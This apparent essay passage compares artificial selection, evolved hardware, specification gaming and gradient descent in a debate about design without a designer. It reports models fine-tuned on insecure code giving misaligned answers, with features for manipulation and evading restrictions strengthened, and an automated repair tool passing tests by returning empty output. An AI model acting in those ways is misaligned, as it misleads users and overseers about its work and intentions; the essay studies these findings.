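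*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares several models after harmful and harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers about 17 to 35 percent of the time, and harmless fine-tuning rarely did. In every model, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get around restrictions, and weakened features for refusing requests, responding to a crisis, using empathetic language and being an assistant. But most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure, so "persona" describes only part of what fine-tuning did.

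According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), fine-tuning draws on patterns the model already had. That would explain why a few thousand examples are enough, and why models from independent training runs end up with nearly the same direction for misalignment. The paper also cites critics who think the effect is less robust than first reported.

A related idea is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training picks one of them as the assistant. On this view, examples of an assistant sabotaging code are evidence that the assistant is a malicious character, and the model then plays that character elsewhere. This fits the experiment with the security class very well. However, a model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time is not playing a malicious character very consistently. *Characterizing the Consistency of the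 Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the idea does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it can account for everything the model does.

### How far the parallel goes

People breeding farm foxes and people fine-tuning models each chose one criterion and got several traits. In the foxes, good evidence supports a narrower set of changes than popular accounts describe, mostly changes in hormones, fearfulness and the timing of development.

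Networks have a rough counterpart to r(G). Each step of fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction that most improves the training score, which can also affect any other behaviour that depends on the same parameters. For a small step, the effect on another behaviour is proportional to the cosine of the angle between this direction and the one that would most increase that behaviour. Like a genetic correlation, the cosine runs from −1 to 1, and at zero the other behaviour does not change. Researchers can calculate the cosine in a model whose parameters are public, whereas breeders have to estimate r(G) from records of related animals. But the angle changes during training, so its initial value may not predict the result well.

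Traits go together for different reasons in foxes and in models. Fox traits can be linked because they share a gene, because their genes are close together on a chromosome, or because the animals descend from the same few Canadian founders. A model's traits are linked because it uses the same internal features for several purposes. A change in context can also break the link in a model, whereas a breeder's reason for selecting the same animals has no effect on a genetic correlation. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce the broad misalignment when users in the training data asked for the code for a good reason.

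In both cases, selection seems to have strengthened something already there. Canadian farms had friendly foxes with white markings before Belyaev was born, and pretrained models may already contain the patterns that fine-tuning on insecure code brings out. This weakens the causal claim about the foxes, because a trait that predates the experiment may have spread for some other reason. It doesn't weaken the claim about models in the same way, because the researchers could fine-tune two identical copies of a model, one on insecure code and the other on secure code, so both started with the same patterns.

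Nobody can rerun the fox experiment from the same starting point, because Belyaev's 130 founding foxes are dead and a new population would start with different genes. To separate the effects of selection from luck, a breeder would need several selected lines and several unselected ones, each taking decades. Betley and colleagues repeated their training on Qwen with five random seeds, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same model and try again. Outsiders can repeat the GPT-4o part of the work only for as long as OpenAI lets them fine-tune that model.

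The percentages also measure different things. If 12 percent of tame foxes have white patches, a breeder can see which foxes have them. A model that gives misaligned answers 20 percent of the time produces its good and bad answers with the same parameters, so developers can't separate out a bad individual as a breeder could. They can train the model further, and Betley and colleagues cite evidence that a fairly small number of harmless examples greatly reduces the effect. They can also go back to the file they had before fine-tuning, while a breeder can't restore an earlier population of foxes.

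Belyaev knew which traits to look for because Darwin had already listed them, but Betley and colleagues had no such list, and their result surprised them. A developer who tests only the skill a model was fine-tuned for will not discover such answers, whether or not they are a malfunction. Even a test for hostility can miss them. Some of the models fine-tuned on insecure code seemed fine when asked the eight questions in plain English, but gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to reply in the format of a Python program.

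## A circuit evolved on a chip and design without a designer

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used selection to turn random strings of bits into a working electronic circuit. Belyaev's foxes and GPT-4o already worked before anyone selected or fine-tuned them, but none of Thompson's initial strings could do what he wanted. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the resulting circuit, which no engineer drew and which Thompson could not fully explain. The circuit is a useful case for an old dispute about whether a thing can be designed if no one planned it.

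### Telling two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell does and which neighbours it exchanges signals with, so changing the bits produces a different circuit on the same chip. The chip had 64 rows of 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell took 18 bits to set up, so a whole circuit took 1,800 bits, and the number of possible settings has 542 digits.

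The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the incoming wave against a clock, or add a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells react within about 5 nanoseconds, while a 1 kHz wave takes a million nanoseconds to repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

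An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidates and breeds from those that score best, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change each number. Thompson's population was 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, tested the resulting circuit and scored it. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of the current strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents. Most offspring combined pieces of two parents, and an average of 2.7 bits in each flipped at random. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

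In each test the chip received ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. A device added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|

so a circuit scored well if its average output differed greatly between the tones, whichever tone got the higher voltage. Thompson chose the two constants, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that just passed its input straight through would score zero. When he had set both to 1, slight measurement effects rewarded these useless circuits, and evolution got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which recorded only whether the output counted as high or low, had also failed. Thompson did none of the wiring, but he had to work hard on the score.

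The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever input it received. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. At generation 2,550, the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the last stray spikes had gone, and the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

The waveforms look absurd because digital designers follow rules that keep every signal at either 0 or 1. The cells are amplifiers made of transistors, and they can also produce voltages in between. Thompson's algorithm did not enforce the designers' rules, so the circuits could use anything the transistors did.

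### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the final circuit mattered. Tracing every path that led to the output eliminated about half the cells. Next, a program picked cells at random and held their outputs constant, undoing the change whenever performance fell. This left a circuit of 32 cells.

A few of the cells that he could not fix in this way had no path to the output. Fixing some of them caused only stray pulses or a small delay, but fixing one severely damaged performance, even though the signal that cell computed went nowhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

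The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution, the chip's temperature had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. It even handled tones that hadn't been used in scoring, producing a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 for any below 1.6 kHz. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began dropping briefly to 0. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone began jumping briefly to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so it could measure time only by the speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

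In a different corner of the same chip, the best string scored about 7 percent worse. Another string from the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could not rely on the quirks of one chip.

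He later explained much of how the circuit worked. While the incoming wave is high, the feedback loops switch off and the logic settles within about 20 nanoseconds. Once the wave drops, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the wave was high. The rest of the circuit turns this behavior into the correct steady output within 200 nanoseconds. The puzzling unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical. Changing those timings in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

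But Thompson could not say how the circuit retained the length of the high part of the wave, because he found no activity during that part. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced the effect. He ruled out several explanations, including pulses too short to observe and heat from the chip, and guessed that some unknown capacitance was slowly charging or discharging. He could still assure a potential user that the circuit is very unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation, because every high half of the wave returns the logic to the same state.

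### An antenna for three satellites

A circuit that may fail in another corner of the chip is of little use to an engineer, but NASA applied the same general method to an antenna that had to work in space. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved it for the Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, whose three satellites, each about half a metre across, studied how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings.

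The specification required the antenna's signal to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions, at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up. The antenna could reflect no more than about 1 percent of the power at the transmitting frequency and 4 percent at the receiving frequency. It also had to weigh under 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide.

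The engineers decided that the antenna would have four identical wire arms. Their algorithm evolved a list of instructions for building one arm, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle", then copied that arm three times. It calculated how well each antenna would perform and scored it by multiplying three penalties, so lower scores were better. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team used two algorithms that described antennas in different ways, and built the best result from each.

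While these antennas were in flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work at angles closer to straight up, where four symmetrical arms inevitably leave a gap in the signal, so the engineers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build accurately, and changed the score to favour an even signal all the way round because the satellites would be spinning. Within a month they had a new antenna that looked like a carelessly bent paper clip. NASA confirmed in a test chamber that it met the requirements, and launched it on 22 March 2006.

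A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38 percent efficiency, compared with 93 percent for a pair of evolved ones. The evolved antenna took about three person-months, and the contractor's took about five. The people who evolved the antenna made this comparison, and it includes only one conventional design, but the chamber test did not depend on the comparison.

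Nobody at NASA chose the angles of the antenna's bends, just as Thompson did not choose the settings of his cells. The antenna was much easier to understand because engineers could calculate its performance from its shape, while simulations of Thompson's circuit never reproduced its success. Evolution by itself therefore does not make a thing hard to understand. It matters more whether the process can use physical effects that people's models leave out.

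### Meeting the criterion and missing the purpose

The antenna's specification described what the satellites needed, but experimenters often have more trouble expressing what they want as a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them.

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and their score was their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or a snakelike motion. Instead the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to fall before the scoring began.

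Another algorithm, GenProg, repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it until it passes a set of tests. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave it a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

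Lehman and colleagues suspect that this gap between what people mean to select and what they do select is the most common surprise in their field. They chose the stories from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection cannot show how often the gap occurs. Thompson nearly had the same problem, since his score, before he corrected it, rewarded circuits that ignored the task.

### Paley's telescope and Darwin's hinge

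In *Natural Theology* (1802) the clergyman William Paley compared the eye with the telescope. Both have parts arranged to suit the way light travels and bends. We infer from this arrangement that somebody made the telescope for seeing, and Paley thought there was "precisely the same proof" that somebody made the eye for seeing. The argument assumes that only an intelligent designer could arrange parts so well.

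Darwin denied this premise. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, quotes his remark that Paley's argument "fails, now that the law of natural selection has been discovered". If small inherited variations arise by chance, and those that help an animal survive become more common, an organ can become well suited to its task without anyone planning it. Darwin's example was the hinge of a mussel or similar shellfish. We can no longer assume that it had an intelligent maker just because a door hinge does.

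Thompson's experiment bears on the same premise, and he could watch the whole process. A defender of Paley might rightly reply that the circuit did have an intelligent designer, since Thompson chose the task, the chip and the score. Many religious believers similarly see natural selection as a process that God set up. But Paley reasoned from the arrangement of the parts to a mind that understood why they were arranged that way. Nobody understood this about Thompson's unconnected cells until he analysed them, after the circuit was already working.

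Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had abolished purpose in nature or explained it. Ruse's *Darwin and Design* quotes the botanist Asa Gray, who in 1874 praised Darwin for bringing teleology (explanation by purposes) back into science. Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him. The two views go back much further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, Plato attributed purpose in nature to a divine craftsman, whereas Aristotle's account did not depend on a mind.

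### Reasons that nobody had in mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) quotes MacKenzie, an outraged nineteenth-century critic of Darwin. MacKenzie complained that, according to Darwin's theory, to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thinks this summarizes the theory accurately and that the theory is correct.

In Dennett's view, natural selection produces things for good reasons, although nobody has the reasons in mind. A bird that distracts a predator from its nest need not understand why this helps. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating", which The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* explains as meaning that they are implicit in the creature's design. People can discover them later, as Thompson did. The reason for the settings of his unconnected cells was that they kept the timing of certain signals right, but neither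 he nor the algorithm had represented it.

We can check claims like this by changing a part and seeing whether performance falls. Only about a third of Thompson's cells did anything useful by that test. The settings of the other cells need not each have a reason, because any setting that did not affect the score could change at random.

In *Function and Design* (1993), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that a thing's function is what it is designed to do, and that the design can come either from somebody's intentions or from natural selection. Kitcher imagines someone who builds a machine without realising that two of its parts need to be connected. A screw falls in by accident, lodges between the parts and connects them. The builder has no intentions about the screw, but Kitcher says the screw has a function because the machine could not do its intended job without it.

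Thompson's unconnected cells are much like the screw. He wanted the circuit to tell tones apart, which required certain signals to arrive at the right time, and the cells made that happen. Kitcher's account therefore gives functions to parts that are hard to classify under theories based on a maker's intentions. *Artifact Categorization and the Modal* describes a standard rule of asking the designer what an artifact is for. Kitcher's account also shows the limits of that rule, since Thompson could have said what the whole circuit was for but not what those cells were for.

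Some critics think Kitcher's account assigns functions too liberally. If a lucky accident like the screw can have a function, then a cell that happened to help in Thompson's first random population had one too, before any selection. They also suspect that Kitcher assumes the notion of purpose that a theory of function ought to explain.

Others deny that there can be design without a mind. Graham, in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, discusses an argument from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, which starts from the observation that we correctly apply words such as "function" and "design plan" to the parts of living things. Such arguments then claim that an intelligent designer could account for this but no natural process could. Graham instead treats a history of selection as a second source of purpose. John Searle also ties functions to minds, but to the minds of observers. He thinks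 we say that hearts are for pumping blood only because we value life, and that without our values there would be causes and effects but no functions.

Searle's argument is hard to test on hearts, but the cases of artificial evolution partly support it. Circuits that told the tones apart scored well only because Thompson wanted a circuit that could do this and scored them on it. But what each part contributed depended on the physics of the chip, not on what he wanted, and he got some of those contributions wrong or never found them out.

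Wasserman challenges the other side of Darwin's comparison, the assumption that human products come from foresight. Hadi Nia and colleagues measured the sound holes of 470 violins and their predecessors, and found that the holes changed gradually over several centuries from circles to the f shape, which made the instruments louder. The pattern is consistent with small copying errors, some of which makers kept because the results sounded better. The first makers did not foresee the modern violin, but each maker could see the instrument and knew roughly what its parts were for. Thompson knew less than that about his circuit.

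### Fitted, selected and planned

People in this dispute use "designed" in at least three senses:

- Fitted: the thing has a structure that makes it good at a task.
- Selected: it has this structure because a process kept earlier versions that did the task better.
- Planned: someone had the structure in mind, and a reason for it, before the thing existed.

A thing can be designed in some senses but not others. In Juvshik's example, clumsy Sophie knocks over wood and glue and accidentally makes a chair. The chair is fitted for sitting on, but nobody planned it and no process selected it. A bridge that collapses on its first day was planned but not fitted to its purpose. The letter-counter that Lindner and colleagues compiled was planned and fitted to its task, but it was not selected from rival versions.

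Thompson's circuit was fitted to its task, though only in one corner of one chip and over a narrow range of temperatures. It was selected for doing that task but not planned, because Thompson chose only the task and the materials. The antenna was fitted to a much more demanding task. It was also selected, though in a computer rather than by testing real antennas. It was partly planned, because the engineers chose a single wire without branches and could give their reasons, but they did not plan where it would bend.

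Sims's falling creatures show that "fitted" and "selected" mean little unless we name the task. The algorithm selected them for scoring highly over ten seconds, and they were very well fitted to that, but they were hopeless at walking.

Paley was wrong to infer that a thing must have been planned because it was well adapted. People who say design requires foresight are right if they mean planning, and Dennett and Kitcher can accept this while using the word more broadly. They would still disagree about whether selection alone can give a thing a purpose, and therefore make it possible for the thing to fail. At 43 °C Thompson's circuit sometimes gave the wrong answer, which is a failure by the standard of what he wanted it to do. But none of the circuit's ancestors had had to work at that temperature, and Thompson wrote that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

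## A network that learned modular addition and whether gradient descent designs

Thompson never found out how his circuit retained the length of a pulse. Researchers understand much more about a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, and can state most of its procedure in a few lines of trigonometry. Nobody wrote that procedure into the network, so the network is a good case for asking whether gradient descent can design things.

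### Addition by angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 80 + 50 = 130, so the answer is 17. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It represents each number as a list of 128 values, and has four attention heads and a layer of 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and kept the other 8,939 for testing.

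At the start of training, the network represents each number from 0 to 112 by a random list of values, and nothing marks 81 as the neighbour of 80. By the end, the lists place the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, and adding 1 to a moves it k/113 of a full turn. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

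At frequency 14, each step is about 44.6 degrees. After some full turns, 80 ends up at 328.1 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. The network represents these angles by their cosines and sines:

- for 80, the cosine is 0.849 and the sine is −0.528;
- for 50, the cosine is 0.341 and the sine is 0.940.

It then combines them in a way that matches two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

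sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here the results are about 0.786 and 0.619, the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. That is also the angle for 17, because 17 and 130 are 113 steps apart and 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns. The network therefore doesn't need to divide to find the remainder.

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

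For c = 17, this gives 0.786² + 0.619² = 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The answer 18 gets only 0.71, but 25 gets 0.998, because it is eight steps from 17 and eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn. The other frequencies separate 17 from 25. At frequency 35, for instance, 25 gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4. The real network weights some frequencies more than others, but it separates the answers in the same way.

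### Fits and ablations

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are noticeably present in the lists for the input numbers, and the later parts of the network use five of those. The small number matters because waves at all 56 frequencies can describe any list of 113 numbers, so a fit that needed all of them would mean little. A weighted sum of the five cosines in the third identity accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency.

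Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced part of the network's computation and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the parts their account left out were slightly harmful noise. When they blocked the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the neurons affect the scores, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 produced by giving all 113 answers equal probability. These experiments are stronger evidence than the fits because they show that the network's answers depend on the waves.

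### Memorising, forming the circuit and cleaning up

The network soon answered every training question correctly but still failed on those it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training questions). Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in copies of the network saved during training. They measured how well each copy did with only those frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found three phases:

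- Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training questions and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From then until about epoch 9,400, the circuit formed. Removing the five frequencies did more and more damage on the training questions, but the results on unseen questions hardly changed.
- Until about epoch 14,000, the memorised answers faded, and the loss on unseen questions suddenly dropped.

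The main cause seems to be weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The trigonometric circuit can produce the answers with smaller parameters than memorising requires, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats training on this task as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, and suggests that no other circuits matter for the loss.

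He, Wang and colleagues (2026) refined this timeline in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which studied two-layer networks without attention. They divided the period after memorisation into two stages. In the first, the network is still reducing its errors while weight decay prunes it, and in the second, weight decay causes most of the change. They also found that the network first memorised pairs that appeared in the training data both ways round, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and that its accuracy on the other training pairs temporarily fell to zero.

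*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that much of the algorithm can be present in networks that give almost no correct answers. Some networks in the experiment were trained with so many wrong labels that they were right only 0.40 percent of the time. Researchers read off the positions of the waves in these networks and used them to build tidy versions, which were right 95.8 percent of the time. Some of that improvement must come from the tidying, since the researchers knew what kind of wave to put in. Still, the result suggests that a network's answers can be a poor guide to what training has built inside it.

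### Corrections and extensions

The weakest part of the 2023 account by Nanda and colleagues was its explanation of the layer of neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they showed what the layer produces but not how. The identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines, but a standard neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero.

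Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, proposed that networks can do modular addition in two ways. They named the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock and attributed its multiplication to attention. In networks with fixed attention, they found another method, the Pizza, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. At frequency 14, the midpoint between 80 and 50 lies at 19.1 degrees, half the answer's angle of 38.2 degrees, so its direction still identifies the answer. But if the numbers are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre of the circle and has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles. One Pizza network, which added modulo 59, was 32.8 percent accurate when only one circle was kept and 91.4 percent accurate when three were kept.

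Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's set-up could make it learn a different algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the neurons in both receive nearly the same input, a sum of the two positions. They then compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found the two types almost indistinguishable. In their view, the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. If so, the original network probably gets its products by applying a nonlinear function to a sum, much as Gromov's handwritten network did by squaring one. The disagreement does not concern the circles at the start or the cosine scores at the end.

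Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" also depends on how much detail the description includes. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe all these networks at a level where Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, though frequency 14, for example, barely distinguishes 17 from 25, and the network combines what remains. The researchers predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fit this well.

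The original network is still public, and Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid examined it again in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (November 2026). The network answered all 12,769 questions correctly. They then changed its inputs very slightly, to values that don't correspond to any actual number. If the network multiplied exactly as the identities require, a tiny circle of such changes would come out as a circle. It typically came out as an ellipse about twice as long as it was wide, and in some regions it was also flipped over. The amount of distortion was almost unrelated to how far the right answer scored above the others. So the trigonometry describes what the network does with the 113 numbers it was trained on, but not everything its parameters would do with other inputs.

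Other researchers have found similar methods in different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in networks that generate images of the answer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models do ordinary addition with a version of the Clock.

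*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on multiplication modulo 113 turns multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is the second power of 3 (since 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7) and 4 is the fourth power. Adding the exponents gives 6, and the sixth power of 3 is 1, which is also the remainder of 2 × 4 = 8. Multiplication had seemed to need a messier algorithm because researchers had been looking for the wrong periodic patterns. Once they arranged the numbers by their exponents, they could see that the network used only a few frequencies.

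### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Gradient descent set the model's parameters, but people easily describe such an algorithm as somebody's clever idea. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says the model "found a smarter way" than adding lengths, as one would with a slide rule. Dennett and Kitcher both accept that natural selection can produce design without a mind, so one way to argue that gradient descent designs is to show that it is relevantly similar to natural selection.

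Gradient descent differs from natural selection in at least three ways. It calculates changes that should reduce the network's error, while genetic mutations occur whether or not they would help. It also works on one network and overwrites its weights at every step, while selection needs a population whose members differ. Finally, organisms pass on their traits by reproducing, and gradient descent involves no reproduction.

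The first difference may matter less than it seems. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple kind of evolution in which a program adds a small random number to each of a network's parameters, keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and otherwise undoes it. Suppose the model is y = wx, with w at 1 and a loss of 16. The program keeps a mutation to 1.1, which lowers the loss to 14.44, and undoes a mutation to 0.9, which raises it to 17.64. On average w moves up, as it would under gradient descent, although the program never calculates a slope.

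Whitelam and colleagues proved that as the mutations become very small, this procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. (In the version that never accepts a rise in the loss, the step size does not depend on how steep the slope is.) Averaging over many runs cancels the noise. They tested this on a network with 7,489 parameters, and the average of 100 mutated networks was almost the same, parameter by parameter, as the network that gradient descent produced.

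The proof connects gradient descent to trial and error only when the mutations are independent and tiny, and it assumes that the loss depends only on the parameters. It also concerns a single network, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as those that change a network's architecture, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The proof therefore does not cover everything that happens in a breeding population, such as the combining of pieces from two parents in Thompson's algorithm.

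Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a more general link. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, divides the change in a population's average trait into a part due to some members leaving more descendants than others and a part due to changes in the trait itself. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, only the first part remains:

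change in the average = variance of the trait × slope of fitness against the trait

Suppose a population has equal numbers of organisms with trait values of 1, 2 and 3, which leave 0.5, 1 and 1.5 offspring on average. The variance in the trait is 2/3, and the slope of offspring number against trait value is 0.5. Multiplying them gives 1/3, which matches the rise in the average trait value from 2 to 2.33. In gradient descent, the change in a parameter is the learning rate times the slope of performance. Frank therefore treats both natural selection and gradient descent as a slope multiplied by something that scales the step. With extra terms for momentum and noise, the formula also covers most other training methods, including the kind used on the addition network.

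Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the members become more alike until the population is in effect one point. The variance then vanishes, so something else has to scale the step. In plain gradient descent, that is a number the engineer picks. This substitution is mathematically legitimate, but it removes the variation that selection depends on. Frank also says that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" but a way of writing down change. The law holds for natural selection, Newton's method and Bayesian statistics alike, so it cannot show that gradient descent has whatever makes selection a kind of designer.

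Frank also notes that natural selection has no formula for fitness to work from. Some organisms leave more descendants, and the population comes to reflect whatever caused that. A learning algorithm, by contrast, usually starts with the performance function and calculates the next step from it. People wrote that function for the addition network.

Something like selection also happens inside the network. He and colleagues found that each neuron begins with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow at different rates until one dominates. The dominant frequency is the one that started out largest and best aligned with the neuron's output. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found that weight decay acts as a survival threshold. Most neurons shrink towards zero, and the few that grow nearly all settle on one frequency. The frequencies compete and some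 survive, but a winning frequency grows in place and does not reproduce. It also doesn't win because it is better at addition. Many other sets of five frequencies would have worked, and the starting numbers largely determined that this network would use 14 and not 13.

### Four tests for a designer

People who design something normally have a goal, think ahead, compare alternatives and act for reasons. We can test gradient descent for each of these, although the result often depends on how strictly we apply the test.

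Gradient descent passes a weak version of the test for having a goal. The training program contains a formula for the loss, and each step depends on it, much as a thermostat's behaviour depends on the temperature someone has set. But the formula covers only the 3,830 training questions, and the network was already doing very well on those at epoch 1,400, when it had memorised the answers. Nothing in the program represented the aim of answering the other 8,939 questions or the idea of putting numbers on circles.

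There is no good case that gradient descent has foresight. The slope describes how the loss would respond to very small changes from the current parameters, which is why the one-parameter model overshot at a learning rate of 0.3. Some versions of gradient descent keep a running average of slopes, but only of earlier ones. Every step towards the addition circuit depended only on the training questions, the weight decay and the state of the network so far, although it may look like preparation that the circuit formed thousands of epochs before it helped with unseen questions.

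It is harder to judge whether gradient descent compares alternatives. In a sense, a gradient compares the current network with all its closest neighbours at once, which is more than an engineer could do. But gradient descent never compares whole designs. The program never evaluated a table of memorised answers against a trigonometric circuit. Both were present in the same parameters, and one grew while the other shrank. Thompson's algorithm did compare whole designs, testing 50 complete circuits in every generation. We might still hesitate to call it a designer, so comparing alternatives is probably not enough to count as designing.

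A person who acts for a reason can notice that the reason is bad. Someone who understood addition would object if a textbook gave 3 instead of 17 as the answer to 80 + 50 modulo 113. Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of their training answers with random numbers. Without weight decay, the network learned both the true and the false answers perfectly and got none of the unseen questions right. With the right amount of weight decay, which the researchers had chosen, it did not learn the false answers and generalised well. Angles wrap around as remainders do, which is a good reason for the network's numbers to lie on circles. This is what Dennett calls a free-floating reason. Nanda found it by studying the finished network, and the training program did not contain it.

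### Three answers

One answer is that gradient descent designed the algorithm. The best argument for this answer is that it treats gradient descent and natural selection consistently. If natural selection can design an eye without any goal or foresight, it seems arbitrary to deny that gradient descent designed a circuit just because it calculates its steps. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues makes that difference look even less important. Anyone who uses "design" for any process that produces well-adapted structure should probably accept this answer. But it could mislead people, because we can usually ask a designer why a part is there, while gradient descent leaves only a record of the steps it took.

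Another answer is that the engineers were the designers and gradient descent was their tool. This fits the network as a whole. Nanda and colleagues chose the task, the architecture, the share of questions to train on and the weight decay, and they got the network they wanted. Architects still get credit for a building when software calculates the loads. But Nanda and colleagues did not design the procedure the network uses. Tracr's compiler turns a procedure that someone has already chosen into weights, whereas gradient descent found a procedure that Nanda and colleagues had to discover afterwards, with a lot of manual work.

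Defending this answer by saying that engineers design whatever their tools produce on their instructions would also make them the designers of the memorised answers and of the distortions that Fuentes and colleagues measured three years later. It would also erase a real difference between this network and Gromov's handwritten one, for which a person worked out the waves before any network used them.

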